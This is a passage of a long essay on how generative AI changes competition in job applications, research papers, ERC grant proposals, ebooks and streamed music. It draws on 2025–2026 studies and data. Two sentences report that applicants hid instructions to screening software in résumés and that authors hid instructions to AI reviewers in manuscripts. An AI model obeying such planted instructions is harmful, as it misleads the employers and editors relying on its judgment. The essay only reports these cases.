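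Applicants think AI helps them. In a 2026 survey described in HRO Today, 84% used it to edit their résumés, and 67% said they had got an interview after using it. Yet candidates are about half as likely to reach an interview as they were five years ago, according to figures from Ashby in HR Dive. Both can be true if AI gives applicants an edge over people who don't use it, but most applicants use it. In the 2026 survey, 93% worried that AI-written applications made it harder for qualified people to stand out.

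How much extra work recruiters do is less clear. Josh Millet, who runs Criteria, told Fortune (2026) that hiring teams spend more time on applications and learn less from each. Criteria benefits from that view because it sells tests that could replace résumés. Each recruiter handles 93% more applications and makes 43% fewer hires than in 2021, according to Gem. Ashby's customers seem to cope better, and their hires per recruiter have recovered from a 2023 low to about seven a quarter. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where applications per hire doubled, recruiters make more hires than they did a few years ago, according to Ashby (2026). Gem and Ashby have different customers, and neither measured recruiters' hours.

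More of the work has moved to interviews. Gem reports 33% more interviews per hire than in 2021. Filling one technical job now takes about 35 interviews and 26 hours of interviewers' time. If each interview lasts as long as before, candidates also spend a third more time on interviews per hire. The extra time could easily exceed what they save on cover letters.

Employers also rely on people they can find or check in other ways. Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report* found that job boards and company advertising bring in about 90% of applications but only half of hires. It also found that someone with a referral is 11 times as likely to get the job as someone who just applies. Referred candidates may be better suited to begin with, and referrals worked well long before AI. Still, an applicant can't produce a recommendation with a chatbot, any more than a reputation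 score on Freelancer.com.

### Machines on both sides

Employers have responded with AI of their own. Axios reports that 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system, and that 38% have abandoned an application because it involved one. An AI interview takes up an applicant's time but almost none of the employer's. A company whose managers only had time to interview six people can now use AI to interview sixty. If fifty-four of them have no real chance, the extra interviews waste their time, which the employer has little reason to consider.

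AI interviews may still help some of those sixty, if the employer would otherwise have rejected them based on their résumés. About half of hiring managers say AI has improved the quality of candidates. But only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people, and jobs take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic.

Automatic screening can also give applicants a new reason to use AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters without indicating which ones it had helped write, and it consistently gave higher scores to the letters it had helped with. The human recruiters did not show the same preference when deciding whom to interview. If employers screen with a model that gives higher scores to its own style, applicants who write without AI may lose to those who use it.

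In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 65% of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants using AI deceptively. Some applicants read AI-written answers aloud in interviews, hid instructions to the screening software in their résumés, or appeared as deepfakes. Interviews may therefore become a less useful signal too, at least when they are held by video.

### Less time per letter, more letters

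On Freelancer.com, employers discounted cover letters almost at once, and workers spent less time on each. There is no sign of the rise in effort that, under the contest models, might come before a signal loses its value.

But applicants sent far more applications. Galdin and Silbert's averages let us estimate how much was spent on each coding job. Nobody has measured this for ordinary jobs.

| Per coding job on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
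|---|---|---|
| Applications | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Minutes per application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| All applicants' minutes | 43 | 68 |
| Applications the employer considered | About 12 | About 17 |

Applicants together spent almost 60% more time applying for each job, although each application took about a quarter less time. The estimate is rough, because click records gave usable times for only 70% of applications, and the later times come from spring and summer 2024. Most of the extra time came from additional applicants. About 134,000 workers applied in the 20 months after ChatGPT's release, up from 92,000 in the 23 months before it, while the average worker's total time on these applications was about 14 minutes, compared with 15 before. The contest model predicts this pattern when entry takes less effort. The number of new jobs per month fell only slightly, so a shortage of work on the site doesn't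 explain the increase in applicants.

The cover letter lost most of its value as a signal while the number of applications rose, and the first change probably encouraged the second. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting a job by 30 to 40%, and afterwards by only about 10%. Applying for twice as many jobs still roughly doubles a worker's chance of getting one of them, as long as rivals don't do the same. If they do, each application is about half as likely to succeed. On Freelancer.com, the chance that an application would win fell by 55%, and employers filled no more jobs than before.

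Most of the extra applications fail the test of equal cuts. If every applicant had sent half as many, employers would have had about as many to choose from as in 2022, when they filled a slightly larger share of their jobs. Some of the increase was still worth having. Workers who had never been hired on the site sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 13%, and some of them may not have been able to apply without help.

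In the wider job market, there is good evidence that people are sending more applications, but only weak evidence that they are spending more hours on them. Someone who sends 239% more applications spends less time in total only if each takes less than 30% as long as before. People who use a service that applies for them overnight can easily manage that, but someone who edits every letter probably won't.

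Applications don't rise everywhere, either. US openings for entry-level jobs rose by 18% in April 2026, mainly in manufacturing and retail, while applications for them fell by 9%, according to data from the recruiting software firm iCIMS cited in Recruiting Headlines' *The Entry-Level Paradox* (2026). Those applicants could use the same chatbots as everyone else, but they had less need to send hundreds of applications because there were more jobs and fewer rivals.

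## AI-assisted research papers and grant proposals

A research paper can be useful even if every journal rejects it, because its authors can post it online and a correct proof is still correct. A grant proposal is more like a cover letter, which nobody else has a use for once the employer rejects it. The proposal describes work that its author hasn't done and may never do without the money. More output could therefore be mostly rebound for papers and mostly escalation for proposals.

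### How much more AI users write

Many scientists post papers online as preprints before a journal has reviewed them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To learn what AI writing looks like, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the wording with that of the originals. They counted an author as an AI user from the first month one of her abstracts looked AI-written.

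AI users went on to post 36% more papers than similar authors on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. Increases by group ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. We would expect this pattern if AI saves the most time for people who write in a second language.

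Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this method produces an apparent increase even when AI has no effect. Suppose a detector flags 15% of papers at random, and researchers' average output never changes. The month before an author's first flagged paper can't contain any flagged papers, and authors tend to post less in such months. If papers arrive at random, output in that month is 15% below normal on average, so a return to normal looks like an 18% increase. Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis with an AI detector and got an apparent rise of about 43%. When they instead flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper", they got about 45%.

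Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the increase. To avoid it, they identified AI users from papers posted in 2023, then compared their output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. It rose by 17% to 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. A comparison with authors who started using AI later, or never did, gave an increase of about 7%, which they regard as a lower bound.

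These smaller figures are more believable, but they don't show that AI caused the increase. A researcher with three half-finished papers has a good reason to try a chatbot, but she might have posted all three without it.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that sophisticated writing is no longer a sign of good research. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its words and sentences, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Editors have therefore lost a rough signal of quality, as employers did when applicants began using chatbots to tailor cover letters.

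### The jump in 2026

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used monthly counts of arXiv submissions, rather than an AI detector, to look for dates when the growth rate changed. Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate. Chatbots had no visible effect on the number of submissions in these fields for three years.

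This is compatible with the smaller estimates for individual authors. If a fifth of authors used AI and each wrote 17% more, total output would rise by about 3%. That would be hard to detect in monthly figures that typically differ from their trend by about 5%.

Growth then sped up between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work alone on long tasks, such as writing and running analysis code. Since December 2025, submissions outside computer science have been 17% above their earlier trend. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 papers, a monthly record. The table leaves out papers also listed under computer science.

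| Papers posted from January to September | Change in 2025 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6% | +44% |
| Statistics | +15% | +38% |
| Theoretical particle physics | +4% | +22% |
| Condensed matter physics | +9% | +17% |
| Astrophysics | +12% | +14% |
| Experimental particle physics | +14% | +11% |
| Quantitative biology | +20% | −3% |

Output grew most in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. In particle physics, only the theorists' output sped up in 2026, although theorists and experimenters share conferences and funders.

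Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. Two-thirds of that growth came from more people writing papers, and the rest from more papers per author and smaller teams. Over the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers rose by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics, and by 44% in quantitative biology, even though total output there fell. As on Freelancer.com, new entrants contributed more to the growth than increased output per person.

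Contaldi's counts can't show which papers involved AI or whether they are any good. Another change in theoretical fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern, although Contaldi knows of none. In under four hours, an AI agent did the analysis for Contaldi's own paper and wrote the first draft. Contaldi estimates that this would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Economics has changed less. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 25% to 50% of working papers by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers had grown substantially, but the paper found "a less dramatic story" in submissions to conferences and journals.

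### Submissions to one journal

Authors who post preprints compete only for readers' attention, but authors who submit to journals compete for limited space. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,957 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* since January 2021, and 10,389 reviews of them. It scored the abstracts and reviews with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years, while the number with little or no AI writing fell.

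The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. An invitation to revise is the first step towards acceptance.

| AI score of the abstract | Under 15% | 15% to 30% | 30% to 70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 2,754 | 771 | 717 | 473 |
| Rejected without review | 44% | 39% | 57% | 70% |
| Invited to revise | 12% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Papers reviewed per invitation | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 9.6 |

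Editors had to screen 32 of the most heavily AI-written papers to find one worth revising, compared with about eight in the group with the least AI writing, so each success took far more of their time. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors rejected these papers because they recognised the writing as AI.

However, AI may not have made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score was no longer significantly linked to the journal's decision. Authors who write weaker papers may rely on AI more. Pangram detects only AI-written text, so a paper with a low score could still contain an analysis done by AI.

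Career incentives seem to explain part of the growth. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they published in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals, which suggests they rewarded staff for it. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the responsive schools grew faster, by about one extra paper per school every ten months. All of the difference came from papers with detectable AI writing. The gap was smaller when the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, and their measure of incentives is indirect. Still, the two groups would have little reason to differ if AI had only made writing more convenient.

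### The reviewers' share of the work

*Organization Science* coped by recruiting more volunteers, increasing its deputy editors from six to 11 and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. This kept the average workload from rising, but some deputy editors still handle more than 250 papers a year.

More than 30% of the journal's recent reviews also contain some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and allowed for differences between reviewers. AI-written reviews were about as long as others but harder to read, with more on theory and less on data. The AI-written reviews had no clear effect on whether the journal rejected a paper, possibly because editors ignored them.

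Machine-learning conferences, which publish full papers as journals do, receive far more submissions. For the 2026 ICLR conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for a major conference in late 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 papers for 2026, twice as many as the year before, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how it added an official AI review to the human ones. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) reports that the AAAI also tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people.

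*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran in 2026 to test whether it matters if reviewers use AI. Some reviewers could use AI to understand papers and polish their own text, and the others could not use it. The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either rule and randomly assigned 10% of them to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the ban and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were almost identical, and reviews were about 7% longer where the rules allowed AI.

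The experiment compared two rules rather than reviews with and without AI, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use admitted going further, for example by asking AI for ideas for their feedback. Pangram classed 52% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, compared with 37% for the others.

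Similar acceptance rates also don't prove that reviewers chose equally good papers. Chance plays a large part in human decisions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates this with two experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Two committees independently judged the same papers, and one rejected about half of those the other accepted. AI could make such choices better or worse even if the conference still accepted about 27% of papers.

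Among ICML reviewers who used AI, 76% said it saved them time and 12.5% said it took them extra time. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many hours the reviewers saved. Since submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, much of the time saved may have gone into reviewing more papers.

Unlike a contest for a single job, ICML accepts more papers when more are submitted. It accepted 26.9% of 12,107 submissions in 2025, according to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), and 26.6% in 2026, when it received twice as many. If all authors double their submissions, they can all have twice as many papers accepted. But universities don't have twice as many jobs for them, so each accepted paper probably counts for less when they apply.

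Authors have also begun to write for AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. In experiments, researchers raised a paper's scores by changing its presentation without improving its evidence. When authors spend the time AI saves them on such changes, competition absorbs the gain and the evidence is no better. There is much less evidence on how authors adapt once a journal or conference tries to stop these practices.

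### Limits on submissions

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two new papers a month. Contaldi expects the limit to have little effect, because most of the growth comes from people who write one or two. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author with three or more papers that month. The limit could have stopped at most that share, and probably far less, since co-authors can take turns submitting. By October 23, arXiv had received 31,672 papers, 14% more than in all of October 2025.

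Journals are trying submission limits too. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) opens by noting that AI has changed many parts of writing a paper, from reviewing the literature to designing a statistical model.

### Do more papers mean more knowledge?

There is a reasonable case that they do. AI can help researchers finish projects they would otherwise have abandoned, and it helps people with poor English publish good ideas. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users were 12% more likely to cite books and also cited newer work, so they may be drawing on a wider range of ideas. The growth since late 2025 is also largest in fields where AI can do much of the research as well as the writing. *Certification under Cheap Generation* predicts that valuable research will increase in that situation.

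Applying the test of equal cuts to mathematics, if every mathematician had posted half as many papers in September 2026, arXiv would have received about 4,100, slightly more than it received in September 2025. People would miss the other 4,100 if they contained correct results that someone could use. We can't tell from Contaldi's counts how many do.

*Organization Science* provides better evidence because experts judged the papers. Those with AI scores above 30% made up a quarter of submissions but only 11% of invitations to revise. That is still 55 promising papers, though their authors might have written some without AI. The extra submissions therefore seem to have added some knowledge, but much less than their number suggests. Most of these papers also predate the models released in late 2025, so the results may not apply to mathematics in 2026.

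A paper is less useful if its authors can't explain it. Goldsmith-Pinkham describes interviews with ten teams whose papers ICLR had rejected without review. Only one team could answer all the questions, and the others struggled or never completed an interview. The papers had already aroused suspicion, so they are weak evidence about the average submission.

The increase in papers has probably added to knowledge in mathematics, where others can check a proof and build on it regardless of who wrote it. The case for this is weaker in management research, where editors had to reject most of the extra papers.

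### 7,710 proposals for 373 grants

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research for the European Union. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers about €1.5 million over five years. For 2026 it received 4,807 proposals and funded 421 of them, or 8.8% (ERC, 2026). For 2027 it received 7,710 proposals and expects to fund about 373, or 4.8%.

AI makes it easier to write a proposal, but the ERC also changed who could apply. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) explains that researchers used to be eligible between two and seven years after their PhD, and are now eligible for the first ten years. Doubling the eligible period would by itself double the number of proposals if equal numbers applied from each year, so the 60% rise could have happened without AI. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) adds that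 more applications came from outside the EU.

Reduced funding accounts for a smaller part of the fall in the success rate. The ERC cut the budget for these grants from €705 million to €594 million. If it had funded 421 projects again, the success rate would still have fallen to 5.5%.

Proposals were already increasing under the old rule, by 13% for the 2025 call and 22% for the 2026 call, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). The success rate fell from 12.2% to 8.8% between those two calls, according to EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*. AI may have contributed to the growth in proposals.

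The ERC's other grants give mixed evidence. Proposals for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026, but by only 3.9% in the second year (ERC, 2026), when AI tools were much better. Proposals for Synergy Grants, which fund small teams, rose by 30% in 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). AI could be the main cause across all these grants only if established researchers used it much less than teams do.

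### Working days behind each grant

To see whether AI saves applicants any time overall, we need to know how long a proposal takes. Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and colleagues surveyed Australian health researchers who had applied for national project grants in 2012. A new proposal took 38 working days on average and a resubmitted one took 28, with an average of 34 across all proposals.

The table applies that average to the ERC, at an assumed salary cost of €350 per working day. The last column is calculated as if AI halved the time each proposal takes.

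| | 2026 call, 34 days each | 2027 call, 34 days each | 2027 call, 17 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 4,807 | 7,710 | 7,710 |
| Total working days | 163,000 | 262,000 | 131,000 |
| Working days per grant | 388 | 703 | 351 |
| Salary cost of applying | €57 million | €92 million | €46 million |
| Cost as a share of money awarded | 8% | 15% | 8% |

Even if AI halved the time per proposal, applicants would spend only 20% fewer days in total and 10% fewer per grant awarded. If AI cut the time to 19 days instead, each grant would take slightly more work than before. These figures are only illustrative. An ERC proposal may take more or less time than an Australian one, and many applicants for 2026 must already have been using AI.

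The cost of applying is a far smaller share of the grant than the 90% of the prize that the ten consultants spent. This is partly because most of the €1.5 million pays for equipment and staff, so the grant is worth much less than that to the researcher who wins it. She gains the chance to do the research and a benefit to her career, and the cost of applying could be a large share of what those are worth to her.

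Rejected applicants can reuse some of their work. In the Australian survey, a resubmission took 28 days, compared with 38 for a new proposal, so about a quarter of the effort seems to have carried over. Planning a project may also improve the author's later research. But Herbert and colleagues found no sign that people who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to win funding. Either the extra days made little difference, or weaker applicants needed more of them.

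Some of the newly eligible researchers may well have better projects than the ERC would otherwise have seen, so the extra proposals could still help it. But its panels now have 2,903 more proposals to judge and 48 fewer grants to give. Researchers quoted by Daily Baltic worry that selection will become like a lottery, while others favor drawing lots among the leading proposals.

### Limits set by funders

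The US National Institutes of Health announced in July 2025 that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one researcher, and none that AI had substantially written. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The cap stops people from using AI to apply in bulk, but a ban on AI writing is much harder to enforce, as ICML's reviewers showed.

The ERC's new rules also limit the number of proposals per researcher, according to UKRO's *The ERC releases its 2027 Work Programme*. The limit is normally one, according to *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. This rules out bulk applications almost completely, but it doesn't limit the number of applicants or the time each spends. The 2027 Starting Grant call, the first under these rules, drew 7,710 proposals.

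## Books and music: more releases for the same audience

Readers and listeners have a fixed number of hours, so novelists and musicians compete for those hours much as the ten consultants compete for the city's contract. But the audience can choose more than one winner. Unlike a rejected grant proposal, a novel that sells only 200 copies may still please most of its buyers. If AI leads to many more releases, some may suit people better than anything they could have found before.

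### Why the best can improve while the average falls

Nobody knows how much people will like a book until it comes out, so releasing more books raises the chance that at least one will be outstanding.

Suppose the appeal of books follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points, and about two-thirds of books score between 40 and 60. The table shows the likely appeal of the best new book.

| New books | Average appeal | Expected appeal of the best |
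|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 65 |
| 30 from the same curve | 50 | 70 |
| 30 from a curve 5 points lower | 45 | 65 |
| The original 10, plus 20 that average 40 | 43 | 66 |

Tripling the number of books raises the best by five points, so the average can fall by five before the best gets any worse. In the last row, human authors still write their ten books and AI adds 20 weaker ones, which makes the best book only slightly better than before.

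Readers gain only if they can find that book. A reader who picks at random from the last row can expect 43 points, down from 50 before AI.

### Ten million ebooks

The last row is closest to what happened on Amazon. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) randomly sampled 331,360 of the ten million English-language ebooks released there between 2020 and 2025. They used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales, adjusted for how long each book had been out. They also used Pangram to check 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books for AI-generated text.

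Authors released about 100,000 ebooks a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The busiest month for travel ebooks in 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month in 2022.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI text | Gain to readers from the AI books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 3.3% |
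| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 7.2% |

AI books drew 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and their star ratings were lower. The number and popularity of human-written books stayed about the same, so the average new release became less popular.

The extra releases made no detectable difference to the 200 most popular new books in each category each month. Beyond rank 600, however, a 10% rise in releases was associated with about 12% more ratings for the book at a given rank, so readers had more books of moderate popularity to choose from.

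The last column of the table measures consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a standard model of how people choose between products. The 2025 gain could be from 3% to 10%, depending on how readily readers swap one new book for another. That is small for a change that more than doubled the number of new books. In the first version, from January 2026, they had suggested that AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. In the revision, they added the AI detector and got much smaller estimates.

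Even 7% may be too high. The model compares each year's releases with the same list minus the AI books and leaves out the time readers spend searching, so it can't show a loss from extra books.

### More books, less money per book

Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT was available released more books from 2024 onwards, so the newcomers did not drive them out. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast this with studies of online image markets, where AI pictures displaced much human work.

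Earnings look worse. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* matched 14,419 self-published genre novels to daily sales records and ran the detector on their full text. Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per selling book in the first 90 days after release fell in seven of eight genres, even for novels with no AI text. It rose 35% in the remaining genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, which AI reached latest and least. We would expect this pattern if AI books were taking sales from other books, but genres differ in many ways, and earnings rose in 2024 before they fell.

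In the same study, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. Some of that gap comes from the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. Every title was therefore new in the first quarter, while later quarters include many whose sales had already peaked.

An established author who releases more books and earns less from each resembles the bid teams of 2025, who sent more bids and won a smaller share. But neither study measured how long authors work, so an author who writes twice as many books with AI could be working more hours or fewer. Only 311 of all 824 adopters raised their monthly output, counting those who tried AI and then stopped. Among the 385 author names that kept releasing books with substantial AI text, 287 did.

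### Ninety thousand songs a day

The gap between what people release and what anyone hears is far wider in music. The French streaming service Deezer runs its own AI detector on every track it receives. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive every day, more than half of all new music on peak days. They account for only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% was typical, genuine plays of AI music made up less than 0.5% of all streams.

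Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, which must hold down their share of plays. Spotify has no such blanket rule, but the result seems similar. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) found that 93% of AI music on Spotify gets few or no plays.

Plenty of human music goes unheard too. Ingham (2026), in *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, calculates that 55 million of the 253 million tracks on streaming services had no plays in 2025. Ingham also calculates from Deezer's figures that human uploads rose only slightly, from about 90,000 a day in January 2025 to 95,000 in April 2026, so musicians as a group neither stopped recording nor rushed out more songs to keep up.

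Some of the AI music does give pleasure. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* that listeners in three studies enjoyed AI songs, and even preferred them, until they learned that the songs were AI-made. Many people also have AI music without realising it. In a survey by Deezer (2026) and the pollster Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services that October, 57% brought at least one such track with them. One track may be a tiny part of a library, and the two groups are different people, but the figures suggest that listeners don't reject AI music on hearing it.

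### Fake listeners and a fixed pool

Deezer believes that most people who upload AI tracks to its service want royalties, which they can collect without an audience. Streaming services typically pool royalties and divide them according to plays. This is Tullock's contest with plays instead of pages, and bots can produce plays. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that fake plays therefore take money from legitimate creators.

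Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of plays in 2025 were fake, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*. At that rate, $80,000 of a $1 million royalty pool would go to people with no listeners if nobody caught the fraud. Deezer removes the fake plays it detects before paying anyone. AI helps fraudsters by letting them spread their plays thinly over thousands of tracks. One American pleaded guilty to an $8 million scheme of this kind, according to The Next Web (2026).

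Still, most streaming fraud involves music that isn't AI-generated. If AI tracks get at most 3% of streams and at most 85% of those are fake, their fake streams make up at most about 2.6% of all streams, or about a third of the fraud.

### Who does the sorting

Streaming services pay to store and check all this music. Ingham reports that Spotify's cloud and IT costs rose by €30 million in 2025, a small amount compared with its operating profit of $2.5 billion. Deezer has stopped keeping high-resolution copies of AI tracks. It announced in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it would also delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months.

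A bigger catalogue can benefit a platform because listeners rely more on its recommendations. Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors that the growth was good because it "makes the recommendation problem even more important". Schnidman (2026) estimates in *Playing to the Algorithm* that if Spotify recommended songs at random, listeners' welfare would fall by about 2% and fewer songs would come out. The loss would presumably be larger if nobody wanted half the new tracks.

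Labels would let listeners do some of the sorting. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of people wanted AI music labeled, and 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer plans to offer such a filter by the end of 2026. Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, has banned AI music. Amazon makes authors declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell readers. All these rules depend on detecting AI or on people admitting they used it. Wu and colleagues released AI songs through 11 distributors, the firms that deliver independent music to streaming services, and found the distributors' policies inconsistent and mostly unenforced. They also found current detectors of AI music unreliable, though Deezer describes its own more favorably.

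Upload limits don't require anyone to detect AI, but Amazon's is very loose. Since 2023, Amazon has let each author publish up to three books a day, or more than 1,000 a year. One romance writer reportedly released over 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and would not have come near that limit. Total releases kept rising after Amazon introduced the limit.

Readers have to do whatever sorting is left. Suppose one new book in five used to be worth finishing, and now one in ten is. A reader with nothing to guide her has to try about ten books instead of five to find one worth finishing, even if there are more good books than before. Star ratings spare her much of this work, but a new book has no ratings until someone reads it. None of the studies of Amazon measured the time readers spend trying books.

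### Has promotion replaced writing?

If anyone can produce a decent song, musicians might spend the hours they save on promoting their music. There isn't much evidence either way. Schnidman estimates a fixed cost of $1.9 million for a song that enters Spotify's Top 200. Few recordings cost that much to make, so a good part of the money probably goes to promotion, and software that writes songs wouldn't reduce that expense.

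People who make AI music seem to compete mainly by volume. Wu and colleagues describe them as releasing many songs across several genres in the hope that one becomes a hit. According to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, companies also sell musicians bots that generate fake plays, marketing them as a legitimate way to build their brand. If many musicians bought these bots, they would all be paying for them while the charts stayed much the same.

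### Extra readers and borrowed readers

For books, Reimers and Waldfogel's estimates let us work out roughly how much of the new reading added to the total and how much was taken from other authors. In their model, the surplus from new books rises almost in proportion to the number of copies people buy.

Suppose readers would have bought 1,000 copies of human-written 2025 releases if there had been no AI books. A 7.2% gain means they bought 1,072 copies in all. In the model, about 126 of these were AI books and 946 were human-written. So 72 of the AI sales were additional, and the other 54 replaced sales of human-written books, a loss of about 5% for their authors. The loss is between 3% and 9% with the other values that Reimers and Waldfogel tried for how readily people switch between books.

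This split is only a rough guide, because it relies on an assumption about switching that they took from their own earlier research. But it implies that AI books make up 12% of sales, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* used a different method and found the same share in its sample of novels.

We can also use the model to apply the test of equal cuts. If a random half of the new books in 2025 had never come out, readers would have lost about a third of the surplus, so new books in general are very different from the consultants' extra drafts. If only the AI books, also about half of the total, had never come out, readers would have lost less than 7%.

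Listeners would miss even less of the AI music, but a huge rise in output can take little of anyone's time. If each track took a minute to make, 90,000 tracks a day would take 1,500 hours, or a working day for about 190 people. The larger costs probably fall on the services that store and check the tracks, and on musicians who lose royalties to undetected bots.

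## The working day of employees who use AI

None of the studies of books and music measured how long authors or musicians work. Employees' hours are easier to trace, through tax records, time diaries and monitoring software on office computers. These sources give conflicting evidence on whether people who use AI work longer days, but the most reliable one shows no change.

### Fourteen minutes a day in Denmark

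The strongest evidence comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matched a survey of 25,000 workers to monthly tax records of their hours and earnings. The workers answered the survey in late 2024 and came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accounting, teaching and software development.

About three-quarters of chatbot users said they saved time. After adjusting for how often each person used a chatbot, the average saving was 3% of working hours, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. Marketing staff saved 6.1% and teachers 0.7%. The Korean workers in Suh and Oh's survey reported a similar average of 3.8%.

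Of the Danes who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks and 29% on more of the same task. Only 7% took longer breaks and 6% had more leisure. Suh and Oh concluded that Korean workers mostly kept the time they saved as slack. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who fills a spare 15 minutes with another task at an easy pace fits both descriptions. People may also be reluctant to say in a survey that they rest at work.

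Humlum and Vestergaard then compared changes in users' hours and pay since ChatGPT's release with those for similar people who didn't use chatbots. They found no difference in either, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. If users had taken the whole 3% time saving as shorter paid hours, the drop should have appeared in the records. Almost all users (97.7%) also said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings.

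Comparing AI users with non-users could miss escalation. If some workers' extra output pushed all their colleagues to stay later, both groups would work longer and the gap between them would still be zero. But the 11 occupations accounted for about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark both before and after ChatGPT arrived, so a large rise in hours across those jobs is unlikely.

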